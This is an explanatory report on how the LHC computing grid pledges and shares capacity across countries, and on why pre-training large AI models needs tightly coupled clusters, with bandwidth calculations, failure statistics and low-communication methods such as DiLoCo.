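Barcelona's MareNostrum is the hardest case. According to *A Subset of the CERN Virtual Machine File System* (2023), its processors have no outside connection, users can't install services on its front-end machines, and it has no CVMFS. The paper's answer to the last problem is to copy in only the part of CVMFS that a job needs. CMS found a way round each obstacle:

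- The pilots and the central system communicate by leaving files on a shared disk.
- CMS keeps copies of its software in Barcelona's storage.
- Jobs reach calibration data through encrypted tunnels that staff open from outside.
- A purpose-built service moves other data in and out.

Even so, staff have to manually copy the extra collisions that a full simulation needs. Boccali and Girone judge in *Report on the meeting with the EuroHPC Federation Platform, and perspectives* that the experiments could not sustain the staff time needed to do this at every European centre.

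Login rules also make automation difficult. Many centres require a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone, which an automated system that sends pilots day and night can't provide. Some American centres accept a known network address as the second proof, together with a cryptographic key.

Lindén and colleagues wanted a method that would work at many centres. They tried it on LUMI, one of Europe's largest supercomputers, and two other machines in Finland. None had CVMFS installed, and all three blocked a container from starting another inside it. Grid jobs need to do this because the pilot runs in one container and has to open a second for the physicist's program. The team's tool, fapptainer, intercepts the request and starts the second container beside the first. CVMFS then runs inside the job and uses about 200 megabytes of memory. ATLAS ran unmodified production jobs on all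 three machines, and CMS ran jobs on two. The method needs an outside network connection, so it wouldn't solve Barcelona's main problem.

Cooperation from the centre can make much of this engineering unnecessary. In 2019 the Italian centre CINECA agreed to install CVMFS, approve the container software and open routes to CERN and to Italy's Tier-1. Its processors could then work as an extension of the Tier-1. The designers of Vega, in Slovenia, took advice from the LHC experiments early on. From April 2021 Vega gave ATLAS an average of 140,000 cores, about a fifth of the experiment's grid processing at the time. By 2024 ATLAS could run all its kinds of production work on most of the supercomputers it used.

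Supercomputers also provide computing time unevenly. A grid site tends to supply a steady number of cores, but CMS has had up to 100,000 cores at NERSC, an American centre, for only a few hours at a time. Independent jobs can use such bursts, but a training run that needs several centres at once cannot.

The experiments still have to negotiate with each centre separately. EuroHPC, the European joint undertaking that buys public supercomputers and allocates time on them, sets few technical rules for its centres. It is paying for a 20-million-euro federation platform with a common login and interface, and NORDUnet's *First release of the EuroHPC Federation Platform* announces the first version. But the platform can't make a centre install CVMFS or open its network. Boccali and Girone expect AI to help open the networks, because centres that have promised to host AI work will have to let in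 outside training data.

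## How countries pledge capacity and whether it has kept up

WLCG buys no machines itself. CERN and the member countries pay for their own sites, and once a year the funding agencies pledge how much processing, disk and tape those sites will provide. Cass (2024) explains in *How WLCG secures network capacity* that WLCG does not secure the links between sites either, and that the participants share that cost too.

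### The yearly cycle

Each experiment estimates the processors, disk and tape it will need in the coming year, and the Computing Resources Scrutiny Group then examines the estimates. The grid's founding Memorandum of Understanding calls for an "independent, impartial and expert body" to do this, in a clause that appears in Law Insider's *Common use of Purpose of this MoU Clause in Contracts*.

In spring 2026 the panel left the requests from ATLAS and LHCb unchanged, but CMS and ALICE had to discuss cuts of around ten petabytes, mostly of disk, according to the notes of WLCG's management board. The panel reports its findings to the Computing Resources Review Board, where the funding agencies and CERN's management meet in April and October.

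Between those meetings the agencies enter their pledges in a shared database. WLCG (2026) set 14 September as the deadline for 2027 pledges. In the database, TRIUMF, Canada's Tier-1, pledges ATLAS 163,500 units of processing, 18.6 petabytes of disk and 56.1 petabytes of tape for 2025. CIEMAT puts an average core at about 10 units, so the processing comes to roughly 16,000 cores. Once the year begins, monthly accounts show how much of the pledge the site has delivered.

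An agency normally commits capacity to an experiment in proportion to the number of authors its institutes have there. If an experiment needs 400,000 cores and a country's physicists make up 5 per cent of the authors, its agency should provide about 20,000. This is only a guideline, and WLCG acknowledged in its 2023 strategy that the memorandum gives it no right to enforce the guideline. At first WLCG compared pledges with author numbers every year, but it stopped during the collider's first run, which ended in 2013. It proposed in the strategy to resume the comparisons.

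Pledges also have to stay level from April to the following March. This lets the experiments plan, but it excludes some cheap capacity. A supercomputer centre with a lot of spare time for two months can lend it to an experiment, but the country can't count it towards its pledge. WLCG would like to accept short bursts as a supplement. By June 2026 it had a task force on planning and pledging, and its board expected the task force to start drafting a document soon.

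### What the memorandum requires

Funding agencies sign the memorandum on behalf of their institutions. Britain signed in March 2006 and Spain in 2007, and by 2023 there were 66 signed copies. Jones (2022), in *WLCG MoU Annexes*, called the memorandum almost "sacred text" because any change to its main body would need a new round of signatures. The collaboration can update the annexes by itself and is supposed to review them every year. *Collaboration Board Meeting* (Meinhard, 2024) records that it had neglected these reviews for about 20 years when its board approved a revision.

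That revision removed a lot of obsolete text but left the required service levels as they were. The main ones for CERN and the Tier-1s appear in a table from CERN and in a paper on the British Tier-1 by GridPP (2014), the organisation that runs Britain's part of the grid:

| Service | Longest delay in responding to an outage | Availability over the year |
|---|---|---|
| Tier-0: recording raw data | 4 hours | 99% while the collider runs |
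| Tier-1: accepting data from Tier-0 | 12 hours | 99% while the collider runs |
| Tier-1: network to Tier-0 | 12 hours | 98% while the collider runs |
| Tier-1: data-intensive analysis | 24 hours | 98% when the collider is off |
| Tier-1: other services, main working hours | 2 hours | 98% |
| Tier-1: other services, outside those hours | 24 hours | 97% |

The delay is the time before someone takes action (Girone, 2012), so a site can meet the limit and still take days to fix the fault. The availability target limits repair time indirectly, because at 98 per cent a service can be down for only about a week a year.

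Sites have generally done better than this. The British Tier-1's availability rose from 92 per cent in 2009 to 99.5 per cent in 2013, and its staff usually responded within 20 minutes. WLCG's 2023 strategy describes availability and reliability across the grid as generally above target.

The agreement has little legal force. CERN's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2004), a draft from March 2004, states that it is "not legally binding" and that members should deal with any default first among themselves, then at the review board. Under the draft, centres promised their best efforts "within the limits of their funding". If a default left the experiments short of capacity, the board would either look for more elsewhere or have the experiments reduce and prioritise their requests. The draft has no fines. The later clause on mismatches between requests and pledges says only that they are "identified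 for action".

A country that falls short mainly risks its reputation. GridPP argued in 2014 that closing the British Tier-1 would be "hugely damaging" to the standing of its funder, STFC, in other long-term projects. GridPP was defending its own budget, but the argument is plausible because the same agencies and physicists work together again on the next experiment. An experiment can also have its own, stricter agreement with an agency. As a reward for taking part, members receive credit in the experiments' scientific papers, under a clause quoted in Law Insider's *Common use of PARTIES TO THIS MOU Clause in Contracts*.

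Best-effort pledges are enough for the grid because physicists can usually cope with a shortage. WLCG (2024) reported that LHCb was short of disk in autumn 2024, so it reduced the data from the collider's first two runs to a single copy. An experiment with fewer processors can simulate fewer events or wait longer for them. A single AI training run across several countries would need much firmer pledges.

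### National shares and money spent at home

National sites of very different sizes provide the four-fifths of the grid's capacity that lies outside CERN. Some experiments depend heavily on one country. In 2014 the British Tier-1 provided about 30 per cent of LHCb's computing and storage worldwide, but only 2.5 per cent of ALICE's Tier-1 capacity.

Spain has committed to providing 5 per cent of the Tier-1 and Tier-2 resources for ATLAS, CMS and LHCb. By CIEMAT's figures, that is about 40,000 cores, 45 petabytes of disk and 70 petabytes of tape. The national particle physics programme has paid about €26 million in direct costs since 2001, and the institutions that host the machines have paid a similar amount for staff, electricity, buildings and equipment.

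Spain has also fallen short. Funding from the national programme fell from about €2.5 million a year in 2007 to about €0.5 million in 2019, against an average need of about €1.5 million, and the country's contribution dropped from 5 per cent to 4 and then 3. CIEMAT mentions no penalty. The physicists made up the difference with money from their institutions, regional grants, European recovery funds and time on the Barcelona supercomputer.

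Barcelona's supercomputer centre now supplies half of Spain's pledged processing, and the Spanish grid sites have stopped buying new processors. The agreement with the centre has no end date but isn't guaranteed to continue. If the centre withdrew, Spain would suddenly lose half its pledged processing. The older machines at the grid sites already have to do all the reconstruction and analysis because the centre can't run that work.

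A Tier-1 centre can span several countries. Denmark, Finland, Norway and Sweden are among those that jointly run the Nordic Tier-1, which WLCG treats as one centre. An earlier version of the memorandum allowed this only as an exception, and required a single technical and operational management so that users couldn't tell the combined centre's service from that of one site. In October 2007 every other Tier-1 had all its signatures, but CERN's *Status of Resources and Financial Plan* (2007) records that Finland, Norway and Sweden had not yet signed.

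Funders accepted all this largely because the money stayed in their own countries. Under the memorandum, each institution finds the funding for its own pledge, and no country has to send money for computers to CERN or to another country. The spending can also support other national research. For example, much of the equipment and software at the British Tier-1 also supported data storage for the Diamond X-ray source and the ISIS neutron source. An agency can therefore justify the cost to a finance ministry on grounds other than particle physics.

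Dividing the work among Tier-1s duplicates effort, because each centre needs its own storage specialists, staff to answer alarms at night and yearly round of purchasing. In 2014 the British centre ran about 2,000 systems and had funding for 19.5 full-time staff. GridPP thought it could manage with 17.5, but warned that at 15 the staff would have almost no time for development and might miss their commitments. If 17.5 were typical, the 14 Tier-1s of early 2025 would have employed about 245 people. That is probably too high, since few Tier-1s serve all four experiments as Britain's does. A single large centre would still need many of these people, but not 14 separate night rotas.

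Some of the duplication is useful, because if one national centre fails or loses its funding, the others keep working. But the official budgets understate the cost, because host institutions pay for much of the electricity and labour. Developers at member institutes also maintain a lot of the middleware, and according to WLCG's strategy, WLCG has no formal agreements covering this work.

### When a country leaves

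A site can withdraw with a year's notice, but the memorandum also requires it to find another site to take its data and to have the review board approve the plan for moving them. The 2004 draft was strictest about storage and included the sentence "Loss of data due to such withdrawal cannot be tolerated". A centre could not even reduce its pledged storage until it had arranged to move the affected data.

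WLCG was slow to turn these rules into a procedure. In 2014, GridPP complained that the management board was working on how to add Tier-1s, in Russia and elsewhere, but not on how to cope with losing one. Ten years later, a site closed without properly telling the experiments, and some data were trapped there. ATLAS asked whether WLCG had a protocol for closing a site, and the operations team promised to look into one.

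In late 2024 the grid lost one of its two Russian Tier-1s, which were at the Kurchatov Institute in Moscow and the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research (JINR) in Dubna. CERN's Council had decided in December 2023 to end its cooperation agreement with Russia, and Physics Today's *With no end in sight for the war in Ukraine* (2024) reports that collaboration with Russian institutes stopped on 30 November 2024. Russia's memorandum with WLCG ended at the same time, which explains why Kurchatov is missing from the 2025 list of Tier-1s. JINR is an international organisation with a separate agreement, which the Council decided in June 2024 to keep.

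JINR therefore still provides CMS with about 19,000 cores, 14 petabytes of disk and 25 petabytes of tape. Andreeva puts this at about 10 per cent of what CMS needs from its Tier-1s. That contribution had stayed level for four years while those needs grew, so JINR's share was probably higher before.

WLCG did not name Kurchatov, or the centres that would take over its work, in its statement on the Russian sites. In late November 2024 ATLAS was shutting down its Russian sites, after which JINR would "stand alone" (WLCG, 2024). Processing would have been easy to move, since independent jobs can run elsewhere. Stored data take longer because every file without a copy elsewhere must be sent over the network before the site closes. Some replacement capacity was available early because funding agencies had provided extra resources in 2023, given the uncertainty over the war, and new Tier-1s were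 joining in other countries. In April 2024 Poland's had just connected to the private network, and one in China was preparing to connect.

The European Union sanctioned two smaller Russian sites, ITEP and IHEP, in 2022. *EGI response to 6th sanction package of the EC* (Ferrari, 2022) describes EGI's plan to suspend them in its register of sites. The experiments' software would then no longer find their machines, and the sites would have to be certified again before they could return.

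An experiment may still use Russian machines outside the pledge system. WLCG strongly discourages this but says it can't forbid it, because it doesn't control which unpledged resources experiments use.

### Whether capacity has kept up

Capacity has kept up so far. Physicists had about 150,000 cores in 2010, and Andreeva counts an average of over 1.2 million running in 2025, an eightfold rise, or about 15 per cent a year. WLCG gives the same rate for the capacity that agencies could add each year, and says that processing, storage and networks have each grown more than tenfold since the collider started. Budgets stayed roughly flat throughout, and the growth came from hardware getting cheaper.

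Demand on the grid grew faster in later years. According to CERN's *Annual Progress Report 2025*, the detectors recorded 39 petabytes of data in 2022 and 252 petabytes in 2025. Over the same period, average transfer rates rose from 52 to 70 gigabytes a second, and the number of jobs rose from 1.3 million to 1.5 million a day.

Processors have been easier to find than disk. Sites consistently deliver more processing than the agencies pledge, partly because experiments also use spare time on supercomputers, commercial clouds and the trigger computers beside the detectors. Storage has no similar extra source, because files must be kept after the borrowed time ends. This is probably why LHCb's shortage in 2024 and most of the cuts in 2026 were in disk.

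WLCG is preparing for the rebuilt collider, the High-Luminosity LHC, with rehearsals called data challenges, in which sites send each other test data on top of their normal traffic. The 2024 challenge aimed for 25 per cent of the traffic expected from the new collider. Its minimal target, 1.2 terabits per second, assumed that data would flow mainly down the tiers, and its flexible target, 2.4 terabits per second, allowed for heavy traffic between sites in every direction. Andreeva reports that the sites met both. The full-scale targets are 4.8 and 9.6 terabits per second. Everyday traffic averages about 60 gigabytes, or 0.48 terabits, per second, so the grid carried five times its everyday load in the test, but the flexible target for the 2030s is twenty times the everyday load.

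The next challenge will run from 22 February to 5 March 2027, with a target of 50 per cent. In June 2026 Litmaath warned that this "may not quite be feasible" with the hardware available. The challenge will be the first large test of FTS4, the new version of the grid's transfer software. WLCG (2026) expected FTS4 to be released in the last quarter of 2026 and to go into use first at CERN. Another challenge in 2029 may aim for 70 to 100 per cent.

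### The need from 2030

According to Andreeva, the High-Luminosity LHC's data will be five times more complex, on top of the tenfold rise in volume. Capacity that grows 15 per cent a year doubles in five years but takes more than 16 years to grow tenfold, and WLCG expects no significant increase in funding. Closing the gap will require changes that CIEMAT calls "revolutionary". The physicists plan to keep fewer copies of the data, store events in smaller formats, speed up their programs and use GPUs.

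The size of the gap is uncertain. In *Run4 IT computing estimates*, Panzer-Steindel (2024) considered an uncertainty of 20 per cent a given and thought the estimates could be off by up to a factor of two. A government that buys computers on a three-year grant could cover a 20 per cent increase in an ordinary renewal, but a doubling would require a special request to the treasury.

Spain's physicists propose to expand the country's computing capacity by 15 per cent a year from 2027 to 2029, while the collider is off, and enter 2030 with about 50 per cent more than in 2026. The experiments need only moderately more capacity during the shutdown but much more in 2030, and Spain can't fund such a large increase in one year. The physicists would buy hardware late in the period, when they expect it to be cheaper. The plan would cost about €4.8 million over three years, including €350,000 a year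 for seven staff.

This plan assumes that prices fall by 10 per cent a year, but in 2026 they rose. Even with the assumed fall, a fixed budget would buy only about 11 per cent more each year (1 ÷ 0.9), which is less than the grid's usual growth.

### AI demand, hardware prices and the cloud

The price increase was the main worry when WLCG met its scientific reviewers in March 2026. WLCG's managers offered to collect prices from the sites and report back in June. They thought they could not and should not rush to recalculate the experiments' needs, though they expected growing pressure to do so.

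In a June talk giving the operations team's view, Litmaath described hardware costs as "badly hit by AI factories", meaning the large data centres that companies are building for AI. A talk is less formal than a decision by WLCG's boards, but others were having the same trouble. LCG-France's *Nouvelles de WLCG / FR* (2026) reported that the price of the wafers used for flash memory had risen by about 250 per cent in a year and was still climbing by about 35 per cent a quarter, and that manufacturers would add no capacity before 2027 or 2028. The grid's total costs won't have risen by that much, because it keeps most of its data on hard disks and tape, which are cheaper than flash.

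ALICE-USA, the American group that supplies computing for ALICE, had a purchase plan for 2026 until what it called a "budget and AI price disaster" (ALICE-USA, 2026). It had bought no hardware from its 2025 budget and did not know what it would get in 2026. Its time on the Perlmutter supercomputer had also fallen to less than half of the previous year's.

A flat budget makes the grid's capacity very sensitive to hardware prices. Suppose a site has 100 petabytes of disk, has grown by 15 per cent a year, and replaces disks after five years, as the Spanish sites plan to. About 15 petabytes need replacing this year, so the site must buy 30 to grow by 15. If the price doubles, the same money buys only 15 petabytes and the site stops growing, and if it triples, the site shrinks. A country that pledged AI processors would face the same problem, probably with a shorter replacement cycle.

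Countries could instead rent capacity from commercial clouds. Litmaath said in June 2026 that the grid's own machines had so far been cheaper, but that this "may well change in the coming years". Cloud costs depend on the contract, the type of work and how well the provider is connected to the research networks, according to WLCG's 2023 strategy. Cloud companies buy the same scarce chips, so they may raise their prices too, although their size could get them better terms than universities get. Litmaath thinks renting processors can make a lot of sense. But countries get the best value by renting for a few months at a time, and they can't count those months as a pledge under the present rules.

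## Why training a large model needs a tightly coupled cluster

Grid jobs are independent, but processors that pre-train a large model together have to combine their results at every step. Very fast links inside one building keep this exchange short. Over links like those between grid sites, the exchange can take several times longer than the computing.

### One training step

Language models train on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Avesani, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *The Life of a Token*, follow one training step of a model the size of GPT-2, which has about 128 million parameters and is tiny by current standards. Eight GPUs share the work:

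1. The software splits a batch of 524,288 tokens into eight equal parts. Each GPU has its own copy of the model and takes 65,536 tokens.
2. Each GPU computes a gradient from its own tokens. At the speed the team measured on one GPU, this takes about 0.6 seconds.
3. The GPUs average their eight gradients in an operation called all-reduce, which gives every GPU the same result.
4. Each GPU applies the same update to its weights, so the eight copies stay identical, and the next step begins.

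A GPU that finishes its tokens early has to wait at the third stage for the others.

Larger models don't fit on one GPU. The weights of a 100-billion-parameter model take up 200 gigabytes at two bytes each, and training typically needs 4 to 10 times that for gradients and other working data. A GPU has tens of gigabytes of memory, or a few hundred at most. Developers therefore have to split the model, as well as the data, across GPUs.

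### Three ways to split the work

The eight-GPU example uses data parallelism, in which every participant has a full copy of the model and works on different data. The participants exchange gradients once per step.

Pipeline parallelism splits the model by layers. One GPU holds the first few layers, another the next few, and so on. Each layer passes its output, called activations, to the next. Activations travel forward through these stages, and gradients travel back. Each GPU exchanges data only with its neighbours, but later stages sit idle until the first activations arrive. Narayanan, Shoeybi and colleagues put this idle time at (p − 1)/m of the ideal computing time, for p stages and a batch cut into m pieces (*Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM*, 2021). With 8 stages and 32 pieces, that is about 22 per cent.

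Tensor parallelism splits the calculations inside each layer across GPUs. The GPUs must perform four all-reduces per layer, two in the forward pass and two in the backward pass. In the GPT-2 example, they perform one every 1.5 to 3 milliseconds.

The table compares the three methods for the same small model on eight GPUs. The totals follow from the sizes and frequencies that Avesani and colleagues give.

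| Method | What the GPUs exchange | Size of each exchange | How often | Total for one batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Gradient for the whole model | 256 MB | Once per step | 0.26 GB |
| Pipeline | Activations and their gradients, between neighbours | 50 MB | Twice per 32,768 tokens | 1.6 GB at each boundary |
| Tensor | Activations and their gradients, within every layer | 50 MB | 48 times per 32,768 tokens | 39 GB |

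Distance rules out tensor parallelism before other forms of parallelism. A signal takes about 5 microseconds to travel through a kilometre of fibre, so a round trip between sites 150 km apart takes 1.5 milliseconds. That is as long as the interval between exchanges in tensor parallelism.

Large training runs combine the methods. Narayanan and colleagues recommend tensor parallelism among the GPUs in one server, pipeline parallelism between servers, and then data parallelism to add more GPUs. When they trained a trillion-parameter model on 3,072 GPUs, data parallelism alone used about 13 terabytes a second of bandwidth between the two halves of the cluster, roughly 37 times the combined capacity of CERN's links to the Tier-1s.

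Some models add a fourth kind of traffic. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, divided most layers of its V3 model into "experts", only a few of which process any given token, and spread them over 64 GPUs in eight servers. The company's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) puts the ratio of computing to communication at about 1:1, even inside one cluster. The engineers avoided most of the delay by running computation and communication at the same time.

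### What two sites would have to send

Suppose two sites train one model with data parallelism. Each site first adds up the gradients from its own GPUs, so only one gradient per site has to cross the link.

A common way to combine them is a ring all-reduce. K participants form a ring, and each cuts its gradient into K pieces. For K − 1 rounds the pieces travel round the ring, and each participant adds its own numbers to the piece it has just received. Everyone then holds one finished piece, and in another K − 1 rounds the finished pieces go round to everybody. Each round sends 1/K of the gradient, so:

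data each participant sends per step = 2 × (K − 1)/K × number of parameters × bytes per parameter

In the eight-GPU example, this comes to 448 megabytes per GPU. If each GPU sent its gradient to the seven others, it would send about 1.8 gigabytes. Better routing can't improve on the ring, because at least one participant in any all-reduce must send as much as each GPU sends in the ring. *Bandwidth Optimal Pipeline Schedule for Collective Communication* (2023) restates this theorem, which is by Patarasuk and Yuan. To send less, the sites would have to compress the gradient or exchange it less often.

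With two sites, the factor 2 × (K − 1)/K is exactly 1. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, so over a 100 Gbps link:

671 billion parameters × 2 bytes = 1,342 gigabytes per step

1,342 gigabytes × 8 ÷ 100 Gbps = 107 seconds per step

DeepSeek trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens in batches of about 63 million, which makes about 235,000 steps, according to *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) by Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. At 107 seconds per step, the transfers alone would take about 290 days.

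DeepSeek's pre-training used 2.664 million GPU-hours on 2,048 GPUs, which took about 54 days, or 20 seconds a step. If a second identical cluster joined over the 100 Gbps link, computing time would fall to 10 seconds a step, but each step would also need 107 seconds of transfer, so the two clusters together would take more than five times as long as one alone.

This result assumes that the run has the whole link to itself, that the link carries 100 Gbps in both directions at once, and that each parameter takes two bytes. Four bytes would double the transfer time, and one would halve it. Software can start sending some gradients while it is still computing others, but here that could save at most 10 of the 107 seconds. The step count is slightly low because DeepSeek used smaller batches at the start.

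How much the transfer slows training also depends on the model. DeepSeek-V3 uses only 37 billion of its parameters for each token, but the sites still have to exchange a gradient for all 671 billion. A model of the same size that used every parameter would need about 18 times as much computing per step, so the 107-second transfer would take up a much smaller share of each step. But that model would take more than two years to train on 2,048 GPUs. A developer would add GPUs to finish sooner, which would shorten the steps again.

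Faster links help a great deal. At 400 Gbps, the speed of Canada's main link to Europe, the transfers would take 73 days in total. At 1,000 Gbps they would take about 11 seconds a step, and could overlap almost entirely with 10 seconds of computing. The larger Tier-1s may have links of about that speed in the 2030s. But if each site had 20,000 GPUs instead of about 2,000, the computing would take only about one second a step, and the link would again be far too slow.

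Epoch AI's own example gives a much longer time, 5,000 years. It assumes a home connection that uploads at 60 megabits per second, uses four bytes per parameter, and counts sending and receiving separately.

A grid job, by contrast, sends nothing to other jobs, so the same 100 Gbps link could supply enough collision data to keep tens of thousands of cores busy.

### When one processor is slow or fails

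The all-reduce can't finish until the last gradient arrives, so one slow GPU delays all the others. If the slow GPU shares a layer with others, it delays that stage of the pipeline, then the whole copy of the model, and finally all the other copies.

Lin, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Stragglers in Large Model Training Using What-if Analysis*, measured how much lagging GPUs slowed training at ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. They used records of 3,079 pre-training jobs from early 2024, each on at least 128 GPUs, to simulate how long each job would have taken if no GPU had lagged. In 42.5 per cent of the jobs, the real run was at least 10 per cent slower than the simulated one. In the worst-affected jobs, 45 per cent of the GPU time was wasted.

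Common causes of these delays were an uneven division of layers between GPUs, texts of unequal length, and pauses while the software freed memory. Faulty machines caused few of the delays. These jobs ran under good conditions, with one type of GPU per job and a network that ByteDance had built with spare capacity. Sites in different countries would probably have different types of machines, so the run's managers would have to give the slower sites less work or make the faster ones wait.

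A failed GPU does more damage than a slow one, because in ordinary training every GPU must be working for the run to continue. The whole job goes back to its last checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights and other training data. Failures also become more frequent as clusters grow:

- According to *FailBench* (2026), Meta had roughly a hundred hardware failures in two months while training its OPT-175B model.
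- *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 466 interruptions in 54 days on about 16,000 GPUs, or one every 2.8 hours.
- On 100,000 GPUs, Meta expects a failure every 18 minutes, according to Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*.

A restart at that last scale takes up to 10 minutes, which can leave only 8 minutes of every 18, or 44 per cent, for training. At 32,000 GPUs the same method lost only 3 to 5 per cent. One reason for the difference is that re-establishing the connections between GPUs takes 17 seconds with 16,000 GPUs but about 200 seconds with 98,000.

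Each such restart wastes nearly 17,000 GPU-hours (100,000 GPUs for 10 minutes), while a failed grid job costs a few hours on one core.

Meta's engineers reduced the lost training time by making the system a little more like the grid. They divide the GPUs into groups, each with a full copy of the model. When a GPU fails, only its group stops, and the others continue with less data per step. The repaired group copies the current weights from a working one and rejoins. This cuts the stall to 3 minutes and raises useful training time to 80 per cent. In tests on 256 GPUs, the interruptions had no significant effect on model quality, but Meta has to extrapolate from those tests to a cluster 400 times larger.

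Being able to continue without failed chips does not always keep a training run efficient. Douillard (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo*, reports a Google DeepMind simulation of data-parallel training under very frequent failures, in which only 27 per cent of the time went to useful work. The simulated system could drop failed chips and continue, according to the underlying paper, *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026).

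Some faulty GPUs keep running and produce wrong numbers, which the all-reduce spreads to every copy of the model. In one 32,000-GPU job at Meta, such errors caused 37 interruptions. Engineers traced them to seven servers, and the investigations took between several hours and several days. If a run spanned several countries, the investigators would need access to every owner's machines.

### Companies that link distant data centres

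Companies do train models across more than one building. Meta spreads its clusters of over 100,000 GPUs across buildings because no single building can hold them. Messages between buildings take 30 times as long as messages within a rack, so each copy of the model stays in one building and only the data-parallel gradients travel between buildings.

*WhiteFibre launches cross-data-centre AI supercluster* (Lagonsin, October 2026) reported that WhiteFibre was selling two data centres 83 km apart, joined by 12 strands of fibre, as a single GPU cluster. According to Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, Google trained Gemini 2.5 across several neighbouring buildings, and NVIDIA tested training a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centres 1,000 km apart.

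Microsoft has the most ambitious network. It connects the company's Fairwater data centres in Wisconsin and Atlanta, which are roughly 700 miles apart (GeekWire, *What is an AI superfactory?*). TechInformed reports that Microsoft added 120,000 miles of fibre in a year. In Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*, a manager describes the result as "a network of sites supporting that one job".

"Supporting" a job could mean exchanging gradients at every step, or generating data for pre-training done at another site. The engineering account in Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) fits either reading, since it describes the network as a way to allocate pre-training, reinforcement learning and other work among the sites. Microsoft's network is therefore weaker evidence than NVIDIA's test that pre-training can be split over long distances.

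### Epoch AI's 23-site design

Epoch AI has worked out what a much larger run would need. It would use 10 gigawatts of power at sites near 23 gas power plants in the eastern United States, each with 300 to 800 megawatts to spare. A 4,800 km ring of fibre would connect the sites, and their combined 3.7 million or so GPUs would train a model for 100 days. The model would have 72 trillion parameters, over a hundred times as many as DeepSeek-V3.

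| | Two-site example | Epoch AI's design |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 671 billion | 72 trillion |
| Link speed | 100 Gbps | 6,000,000 Gbps |
| Computing per step | 10 seconds | 4.8 seconds |
| Exchange per step | 107 seconds | 0.22 seconds |

Epoch AI estimates that a 100-day training run on 2,000 trillion tokens could use batches of up to 1.1 billion tokens before larger ones stopped helping much. At that batch size, the run takes 1.8 million steps, or one every 4.8 seconds. Epoch AI allows the data exchange in each step to take at most 5 per cent of the computing time, or about 250 milliseconds.

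Each site splits its traffic evenly between the two directions around the ring, sending about 1.15 million gigabits each way. At 6 million Gbps this takes about 190 milliseconds. Distance adds only 24 milliseconds, because only data-parallel traffic crosses between sites and it needs one exchange per step. Even if none of the exchange overlapped with the computing, the run would take at most five days longer.

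Such a fast network is affordable because it costs little compared with the data centres it connects. Epoch AI estimates about $290 million for the fibre and its installation and $120 million for the switches, against about $90 billion to build the data centres. The estimate omits the transceivers that convert signals to light and back. The ring would need about 345,000 of them, and if each cost $5,000, the network's price would rise to about $2.1 billion, still only 2 or 3 per cent of the construction cost. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* quotes an industry analyst who puts Microsoft's fibre deals at more than $10 billion. Those deals probably cover much more than one training network, but they suggest that real networks cost more than Epoch AI's estimate.

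So the run is possible despite the limits of bandwidth and distance, but the design assumes a single owner who installs the same type of server everywhere. The sites can differ in size, since each gets a share of the batch in proportion to its capacity, but they must have the same priorities. A site that lent its GPUs to another user for an afternoon would hold up the other 22 or force them to continue without it. Researchers quoted by Transformer think only about a dozen companies have enough computing power for such runs, even across several sites.

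Epoch AI also doesn't calculate the effect of failures, though it acknowledges that long links add new ones. At the failure rate Meta expects, 3.7 million GPUs would have a failure about every 29 seconds, or one every six steps. A run that restarted after each failure would make no progress, so it would need a method like Meta's, which continues without the failed group. Whole sites fail too. If each of the 23 sites were available 98 per cent of the time, as the grid requires of a Tier-1's link to CERN, and they failed independently, all 23 would be up at once only 63 per cent of the time (0.98²³).

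Epoch AI expects companies to prefer single large campuses for as long as they can get the power, because one campus is simpler to run and can handle future training methods that need more communication. It expects companies to spread a training run over distant sites mainly when the run needs more than about 10 gigawatts.

An international project might also have to send data across an ocean. MAREA, a large transatlantic cable, carries 200,000 Gbps in total, a thirtieth of the bandwidth each link in Epoch AI's ring needs. Even using the whole cable, the 72-trillion-parameter run would need almost 6 seconds to send one step's gradients, longer than the 4.8 seconds needed to compute the step. Sites on two continents could train a model of that size together only if they exchanged much less data.

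## Methods that let distant clusters train one model

Sites can cut the traffic between them by exchanging updates less often. With DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication training, each site trains its own copy of the model for tens or hundreds of steps before the sites combine their results. With two to four sites, model quality drops little or not at all, at least for models of up to 10 billion parameters. Developers have used related methods to train a 72-billion-parameter model over the internet.

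### How DiLoCo works

Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, adapted the method from federated learning. One round has six steps:

1. Every site starts with the same copy of the weights.
2. Each site trains its copy for H steps on its own share of the data, without contacting the others.
3. Each site subtracts its new weights from the ones it started with and sends the difference.
4. The sites average these differences.
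5. They use the average to update the shared weights in an "outer step". This step has momentum, meaning that some of the movement from earlier rounds carries over.
6. Every site copies the new shared weights, and the next round begins.

Inside each site, the GPUs still exchange gradients at every step over their fast links. In symbols, a round is:

Δᵢ = θ − θᵢ

Δ = (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + …) ÷ K

v′ = μv + Δ

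θ′ = θ − η(Δ + μv′)

Here θ is the shared weights at the start of the round, and θᵢ is the weights at site i after its H local steps. Δᵢ is the difference between the two, and Δ is the average of these differences across all K sites, used in place of the gradient in an ordinary update. The running total of past averages is v, which starts at zero, and v′ is its new value. The momentum μ, often 0.9, sets how much of the total carries over. The outer step size is η, and the new shared weights are θ′.

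Suppose a single weight starts the round at 1.00, and one site moves it to 0.90 and another to 0.94. The average difference is 0.08, so simple averaging would set the weight to 0.92. If the running total is 0.05 and η is 0.6, the formula gives about 0.88, which is further from 1.00 than either site moved it. Momentum speeds up changes that keep going in the same direction from round to round. Douillard and colleagues got poor results when they left it out and simply averaged the sites' weights.

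The test used eight workers, a model of 150 million parameters and 500 training steps between exchanges (H = 500). The model reached a perplexity of 15.02, against 15.30 for ordinary data-parallel training with the same data and computing. (Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, so lower is better.) Raising H from 50 to 1,000 cut traffic to a twentieth but increased perplexity by 2.9 per cent.

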